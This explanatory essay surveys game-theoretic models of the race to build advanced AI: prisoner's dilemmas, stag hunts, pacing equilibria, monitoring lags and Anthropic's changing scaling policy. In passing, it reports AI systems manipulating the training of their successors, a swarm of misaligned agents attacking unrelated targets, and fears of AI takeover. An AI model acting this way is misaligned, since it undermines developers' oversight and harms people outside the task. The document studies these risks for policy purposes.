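| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the danger in every column where there is any risk. Adding teams raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

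Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to weigh the small chance that cutting safety will decide the race against the danger it adds if it was going to win anyway. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows that it has to cut safety. AI companies may still have reason to share some information. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skimping on safety gains a team a lot, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Their result also concerns knowledge of a rival's capability, not of whether it has kept a safety promise. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Drew Fudenberg and Koh's model of two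 firms advancing over time.

### Racing when the prize is worth less than nothing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a disaster has a payoff of 0, so no team expects to end up worse off by taking part. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that firms may keep racing even if reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

In their model, firms believe that being first to AGI is enormously valuable, and an unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the market passes a critical size, the expected value of reaching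 AGI becomes negative, but the firms still race.

A firm that drops out of the race would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four equal firms race for a prize worth 10 and run a 40% risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 20. Each firm's expected value is 0.6 × 10/4 − 0.4 × 20 = −6.5. If one firm leaves and the risk falls only to 38%, that firm's expected value is −0.38 × 20 = −7.6. It does better by racing, although each firm would get 0 if all four stopped.

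In this example, the firm would leave only if its departure cut the risk from 40% to below 32.5%. A firm's choice therefore depends on how much danger it adds to the race, which may be small even if the race as a whole is very dangerous. A leader whose withdrawal would slow the entire field could have a stronger selfish reason to stop than a firm in fourth place.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which firms choose when to invest. It describes a "suicide region" where competition makes firms deploy as fast as possible despite expecting a loss. Fear of a shared catastrophe does not restrain these firms the way it is supposed to under mutually assured destruction, because the catastrophe hits everyone but only the winner gets the prize. The paper considers remedies such as making firms liable for the harm they cause and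 sharing the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals should then slow down too. They also found that limiting firms' computing power can make them less safe, since when there are only a few firms, more resources may let each spend more on safety as well as speed. A cautious public project could also encourage private firms to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may have a selfish reason to call for regulation, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to cut safety. Executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it could therefore be sincere.

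*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into three parts: wanting the benefits sooner, ignoring the danger to others, and trying to beat rivals. The first two could tempt even a company with no competitors to move faster than is good for everyone else.

### RAND's dividing line

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, models a race between two countries. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets *A* and the second gets a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates,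 the greater risk of catastrophe reduces each country's payoff by *c*.

If both stay at the baseline, each can expect (*A* + *B*)/2. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second gives

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

The first term is the value of a better chance of winning. If it is greater than *c*, each country accelerates no matter what the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

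For example, let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, so that the better chance of winning is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If *c* is 2, staying at the baseline together gives each country 6, but accelerating alone gives 6.4. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone gives 5.4. Combined with Askell and colleagues' condition, these numbers imply that a country should stay at the baseline if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is at least 2.4/*c*. This threshold is 80% when *c* is 3 and 40% when *c* is 6, so greater fear of the outcome can make up for less trust.

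In this model, a country that is sure its rival will accelerate does better to accelerate too, however large *c* is. The rival's acceleration has already exposed both countries to the full danger, so joining in adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. If a second reckless country made a catastrophe more likely, holding back might be the better choice even without an agreement.

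### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Advocates of racing often argue that a country can't safely hold back when a rival might continue. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement near superintelligence would probably be very unstable, since a country could gain so much by breaking it. Hunter Ash, who describes himself as very far from an "AI safetyist", argues that deterrence can't work as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without firing it, but he thinks that building AGI and using it are the same act, and that a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds. He concludes that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

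*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, disputes that figure. In its model, both sides get 0 if neither builds. If one side wins and controls its AI, it gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. If nobody controls the AI, each side loses *D*. A side that builds alone can therefore expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, where *q* is the chance of losing control. This is worse than a joint pause if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*).

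If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times as bad, it is 1%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. The post concludes that an agreement with China should be possible in principle, based on the AI company leaders' own estimates.

But passing the threshold makes cooperation only barely possible. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that sees a 12% chance of doom should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that the other will. At a 20% chance of doom, it needs to be 44% sure, and at 50% only 11%. The fear of losing doesn't change the threshold, but it raises the trust needed, because a side that pauses alone may be at the winner's mercy.

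Two people can agree that the race is a stag hunt and still disagree about how likely cooperation is. Katzke and Futerman, who call it a "trust dilemma", give a country a payoff of 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects alone, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates alone. (Their printed table seems to list the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if a country is more than about 11% sure that its rival will cooperate, compared with 67% in the stag hunt described earlier, which had less extreme payoffs. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even a very imperfect way of checking on a rival could be enough.

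In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace had already shown how the game changes as the danger grows. In her version, a side loses 1 by building and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone, and everyone loses 10 if doom occurs. She worked through the cases of no danger, certain doom and a 50% chance of doom. Her numbers imply the following ranges.

| Chance of doom if anyone builds | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds | Game |
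|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build | Stag hunt |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back | Pausing pays alone |

Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs and that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of research. She also distinguishes between people racing and a situation that rewards racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, she compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

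A state could benefit from pausing alone even if the risk of catastrophe were much lower than 90%. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that a state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses to make its AI safe may still win, without that risk. Pausing therefore makes the outcome safer even if the rival races, unlike in RAND's model. The result depends on *C*, the harm from losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1.

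Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then imply that both states race if *C* is below about 1.6 ("Preemption"). Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt ("Trust"), and above 8.9 each does better to pause whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). If the loser gets 30% of the value of a safe win, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so an offer to share the benefits could make a pause easier to agree on.

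They also describe a case called Subversion, in which the leader pauses but the weaker state races. For example, with a capability lead of 0.2 and *C* = 2, the weaker state takes the risk because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. An agreement would then have to give the weaker state some reason to stay behind.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. But much of their evidence is polls, open letters and summits from 2023 and 2024, which show that concern has spread but not that any government rates the harm from losing control above the model's thresholds. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

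The size of the prize is just as uncertain. One reader of the philosophy teacher's post replied that the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of doom, since the winner might shape the whole future. For an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly might also mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. In the post's model, a decision-maker who believed this would race at any risk below 50%. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that government officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

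Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum object on different grounds in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. A government that treats its rival's behaviour as fixed will miss this effect.

### What the models leave out

These models treat a country or company as one player with one set of payoffs, but the people who decide may gain more from racing than the people they represent. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. Roussel and colleagues similarly observe that a governing party facing an election may choose a policy that helps it stay in power but is bad for the country in the long run.

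Most of the models also leave out the possibility that one participant's safety research helps another. Grace built a model in which half of a player's safety work benefits its opponent. In one example, the opponent puts all its effort into speed, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a player that works only on safety is certain to lose the race. The player still does best by working only on safety, because making the opponent's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning recklessly. A firm could act on this only if its rival were willing and able to use the firm's findings.

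The models also don't capture how unclear defection can be. Companies invest in safety to different degrees, and Askell and colleagues point out that a company may neglect it without foreseeing the consequences. Its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has broken an agreement. Abraham and colleagues add that speed may not help a firm win, since minor accidents could turn the public against AI and stall AI progress.

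Real firms and governments make these choices many times. Askell and colleagues think single-decision models are more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because participants who expect to meet again can build trust and punish betrayal. But Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as the end of the game, after which the loser might have no chance to retaliate.

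## When can rivals hold each other to a slower pace over time?

The main reason to think firms in a prisoner's dilemma could hold one another to a slower pace without an outside enforcer is that they face the same rivals repeatedly, in what is called a repeated game. A firm that breaks an agreement will have to deal with those rivals again, and it could lose more from the end of their cooperation than it gained by defecting.

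### The threat to stop cooperating

Suppose two firms repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Each follows a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

A firm that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

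δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the threat isn't enough to deter defection.

The threat is believable because once each firm expects the other to defect, defecting is the best either can do. For the same reason, two firms that defect from the start are also in equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm ends cooperation for good.

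### Why an AI race weakens the threat

The discount factor depends on patience and on the chance of another round. If a firm values next round's payoff at 95% of today's and sees a 10% chance that the race will end first, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If it sees a 50% chance, δ falls to 0.475 and cooperation breaks down. The problem is worse if the firms know which round is the last. Neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

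Defecting may end the race. If a head start could win the whole market, raising T from 5 to 20, the threshold would rise to 17/19, or about 0.89. That assumes the loser can still retaliate. If it can't, and the winner gets more than R in every later round, defecting is the better choice however patient the rivals are.

Defection is also easy to hide in an AI race. If a rival takes *k* rounds to notice a firm's defection, the firm collects T for *k* rounds before punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the example, the discount factor must be at least 0.71 if detection takes two rounds and 0.84 if it takes four. This monitoring lag, the time between a participant's action and its rivals' discovery of it, matters a great deal in a more realistic model.

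### Racing and pacing in continuous time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time instead of in rounds. Each firm develops AI at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (an all-out race), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions are ready for, rises at a constant speed *g*, also between 0 and 1.

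There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a hazard rate λ that may grow with the distance above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger, because the capable model still exists. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*), where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

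In this model, a firm paces when it moves along the threshold at exactly speed *g*. Let α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and let the hazard λ be the same at any distance above the threshold. Both firms start on the threshold. If both pace, profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) = 0.5 and are discounted at rate 3, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times the initial rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at rate 1, but the hazard is added to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ) = 1/(2 + λ) times the initial rate of profit.

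| Hazard λ | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of both pacing. Here it is 0.5. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer joint racing. A slower rival only makes a racing firm richer, so each firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing, and no threat can keep them pacing forever.

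A hazard of 0.3 means a 26% chance of disaster within one unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their own profits, so the firms race despite this risk. Firms that also counted the harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, or 1 in the example. Above it, a firm on the threshold with a small lead does better to slow to speed *g* even if its rival keeps racing, because a period of safety is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up. A firm that is level with a racing rival doesn't have this option, because the rival will cross the threshold and expose them both.

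Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Pacing can last because each firm sees at once what the other is doing. If one speeds up, the other does too, so the first firm never gets ahead and ends up with 0.37 instead of 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as joint racing. The proof covers a wide range of profit functions.

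But one firm can't bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of their examples, where the hazard grows with distance, a leader is at the threshold with its rival slightly behind. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and the rival then races on, the leader gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races immediately. The difference is less than 2%, but the leader still races if it expects no cooperation in return.

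Whether firms can hold each other to a slower pace also depends on how early they start. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause and live with the danger until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.7, the formulas imply that waiting is worthwhile only if the firms are less than about 0.035 above the threshold, a distance two firms racing from the threshold would cover in 0.07 units of time. Past that point, they would rather keep racing than wait, although both would have preferred to pace from the beginning.

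Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at 0.7. However, if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

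### Hidden models and the monitoring lag

AI companies train models and use them internally before outsiders know what the models can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a company deploys a new capability, its rival can't see it, and the capability creates no profit or danger.

A firm that secretly starts racing while its rival paces builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival finds out. The rival then races as well, but it never makes up the lost ground. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.7, secret racing is worth

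0.455 − 0.084 × exp(−2.2*L*)

With no lag, this is 0.37, the same as for an open race. It rises with *L* and reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.20. With any longer lag, cheating is worth more than pacing, and pacing collapses. At *L* = 0.20, the cheater's lead is only about 0.1. This makes its later profits about 10% higher than if the rival had kept level, but the advantage lasts until a disaster happens.

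The same formulas give the longest lag that pacing can survive at other levels of danger.

| Hazard λ | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

These units don't translate easily into months. In one unit of time, a joint race multiplies profits by about 2.7. If that took a year, a lag of 0.20 would be about ten weeks, but a discount rate of 3 would make firms unrealistically impatient, valuing a dollar of next year's profit at five cents today. The figures therefore illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how quickly real rivals need to catch each other.

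The mechanism suggests that an agreement about releases alone would be fragile, because a lab could honour every release date while racing ahead internally. Keeping a model private for months of extra testing is a real precaution, but it also leaves rivals uncertain about the lab's progress for longer unless someone independent can verify that progress. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

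This seems to contradict the earlier finding by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. But teams in their model choose a safety level only once, whereas a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond later to what it sees. The prospect of that response keeps its rival to the slower pace.

### What the model assumes away

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader earns more than its rival but never wins outright, so the rival always has some power to retaliate. The model also assumes that AI does not speed up AI research. Both firms have the same top speed, so a hidden head start stays the same size once the other firm begins racing. If better AI helped a firm build still better AI, the head start would grow, and the longest tolerable lag would presumably be shorter.

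The model has only two firms, so no third company can race ahead while they slow down. It also assumes that development costs nothing, which probably makes a slower pace look harder to sustain than it is, since a real firm that slows down saves some of the billions it would have spent on training. The safety threshold in the model rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, although real firms could raise it faster by moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

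The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is also doubtful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, names as one danger that AI systems working inside an AI company could manipulate the training of their successors. A secret race could then endanger everyone before any rival could respond.

Above all, both firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is. Anthropic has found thresholds of this kind much harder to apply in practice. In some cases, its AI models came close to a level that called for stronger safeguards, and the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. Anthropic (2026) gives biological weapons as an example. Its AI models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. By the time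 longer laboratory studies finish, more powerful models are available. Two firms that can't agree on whether one of them has crossed the threshold will also disagree about whether to retaliate.

### How near is the finish?

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes a finish line. Players need *W* development steps to reach AI supremacy, which carries a large prize, and they earn smaller benefits at each step. A player who skips safety precautions avoids their cost and works *s* times as fast, but risks a disaster that wipes out the player's gains.

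Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to imitate more successful players and occasionally try something different. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and others are conditionally safe, which means they take precautions in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move.

When the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else. Let the prize be worth 1 per round of safe work, and let *q* be the probability of disaster for a player who never takes precautions. Two safe players share the prize and get 1/2 each per round. Two reckless players finish *s* times as fast but may lose everything, so each can expect *s*(1 − *q*)/2 per round. The pair does better with precautions if *q* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

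But a reckless player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth *s*(1 − *q*), and leaves the safe player with nothing. If a player is equally likely to meet either kind, safe players average 1/4 and reckless ones average 3*s*(1 − *q*)/4. Imitation therefore favours safe play only if *q* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes a player 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the players would all be better off being careful, but recklessness spreads. In simulations with 100 steps, 81% of the population was reckless at a 75% risk of disaster, and hardly anyone was at 90%. Adding more teams widens the range in which recklessness spreads, because it becomes more likely that at least one team is reckless.

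Copying the opponent doesn't help when the finish is near. A conditionally safe player falls behind in the first round, and although it then abandons its own precautions, it never catches up and loses the entire prize.

In a race of a million steps, the prize hardly matters compared with the benefits along the way. At the same 75% risk, only 13% to 20% of the population was reckless in the two cases Han and colleagues illustrate. The conditional strategy worked well even when players were seldom caught skipping precautions, and in that case it did better than always taking precautions. Reciprocity alone kept most players taking precautions, whereas the short race needed some outside reward or penalty.

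This model assumes a population of 100 imitators, whereas AI has three or four leading labs. Its disaster also harms only the players, which is why recklessness sometimes comes out as the better choice. Even so, both models imply that retaliation works only if it comes while there is still something to lose. Han and colleagues warn that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and weaken precautions. This is a problem for anyone calling for a slowdown, because the main reason to slow down now is that powerful AI may be close.

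### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, made an unconditional commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, so a firm that moves first can sometimes get its rivals to follow.

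On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment and blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

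Besides competition, Anthropic cited uncertainty over its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build by itself. One example was the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND describes as "currently not possible". The promise was also never tested. Anthropic had introduced the safeguards required so far at reasonable cost, and it acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and others went ahead. It acted on a forecast that its rivals would defect, much as a firm in a stag hunt does when its estimate of *p* is too low.

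Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a set of plans it intends to carry out regardless of what others do, and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to follow the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In Han and colleagues' terms, the company moved from unconditional to conditional safety.

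There is a case for making the promise conditional, because this rewards rivals for slowing down when they would otherwise lose nothing by racing. But Han and colleagues' conditional players start by taking precautions, while Anthropic's promise first requires it to be confident about others. If every lab made the same promise, they could all race indefinitely without breaking it.

The change may also have made future promises less believable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep it. Anthropic (2026) then issued four more versions of the policy by July. A rival will find it hard to rely on rules that can change every few weeks, even though a company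 may have good reasons to revise them as AI changes.

### From a petition to a six-week delay

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 avoided the problem of who should slow down first. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, and did not ask any lab to slow down in the meantime. It eventually drew 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman told reporters that a slower pace was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

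One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, saw the statement as a way to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge is useful in a game with more than one equilibrium, because a firm that privately wants to slow down can't act on that until it knows that the others want to slow down too, and that they know it does. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

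In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked companies to slow down. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked unrelated targets had shown what misaligned models might do. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

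His plan also takes hidden defection into account. He calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He notes that some coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

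On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei explained that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (as quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

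Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. This would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

These steps look substantial in terms of lost lead, but much smaller in terms of how long they would delay dangerous AI. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the six-week delay, during which Anthropic's other research and development continues, pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. They suspect their model slightly understates the delay. If Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, they expect it to put off the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the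 automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the same milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all depend on one group's forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but all are far short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

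Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop. He first read the September essay as an offer to slow to about 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after seeing the details.

In the theory of repeated games, small steps can still be useful, because a firm that delays for six weeks finds out whether its rivals will respond and loses less than it would by pausing for a year. But rivals would find it hard to tell whether the firm was cooperating or acting in its own interest. Anthropic would benefit from protecting its weights better even if nobody followed its example, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader facing a high enough hazard slows down out of self-interest. Rivals would learn more from a delay that didn't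 benefit the firm itself.

A larger slowdown need not cost the companies as much as it seems. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors check the figures, and a cap limit how much goes to capabilities research. In their example, a lab moves most of its capabilities-research computing power to serving customers, so it earns more during the slowdown. This raises the payoff R. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think even that delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

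### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Companies that agree to slow down together can look like a cartel. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the danger of commercial incentives, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh mention similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

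The critics can cite Amodei's September essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. An agreement that held every firm to the same speed would keep the firms in their current order.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing while the leader slows down until it catches up, and then they advance together. A limit that applied only at the frontier could have a similar effect, since companies further back would be free to close the gap. The rules could still favour big companies if testing and auditing were too expensive for small ones. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, but how far a law did so would depend on its details.

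In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic does not have to be in front to lead by example, since Amodei admits that a company can do so from second place.

Letting the follower catch up is least acceptable when the follower is China. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety but also to keep the export controls that hold back its AI industry, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

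Other proposals rely on a harsher threat than a renewed race. Fudenberg and Koh cite work by Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project on how the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. In the simple repeated game, if the payoff after a defection falls from 1 to −3, the discount factor needed for cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The harsher threat also makes a false alarm far more dangerous, since a government that wrongly suspected its rival of cheating might attack it.

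## How do credit disputes and plagiarism damage joint work?

Partners can quarrel over who deserves credit, and they tend to confuse three different acts when they do. Misattribution means crediting the wrong person or leaving out someone who earned credit, by accident or on purpose. Plagiarism means passing off another person's work as one's own. Licensed reuse means building on someone's work with permission, and it is legitimate if the user follows the terms, which may include naming the source. A partner who suspects plagiarism may stop sharing even if the cause was an honest mistake.

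### Why scientists publish results but hide progress

Science mostly follows the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it public first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1957 that property rights in science come down to one, which is having others recognize the scientist's part in a result.

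The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained the rule as a solution to two problems. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) restates their argument. The first problem is that outsiders can't see how hard a scientist works, so a reward for effort would also go to people who only claimed to have worked hard. The rule rewards a published discovery instead, which others can check. The second problem is getting scientists to disclose what they find. Under the rule, they earn the credit only by giving up exclusive possession of the result. Runners-up usually get nothing because it is hard to tell how close they were, and a loser could copy the winner's result and claim to have reached it independently.

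The philosopher Michael Strevens offers a different explanation in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argues that the priority rule distributes scientists and money among competing research programmes in the way that most benefits society.

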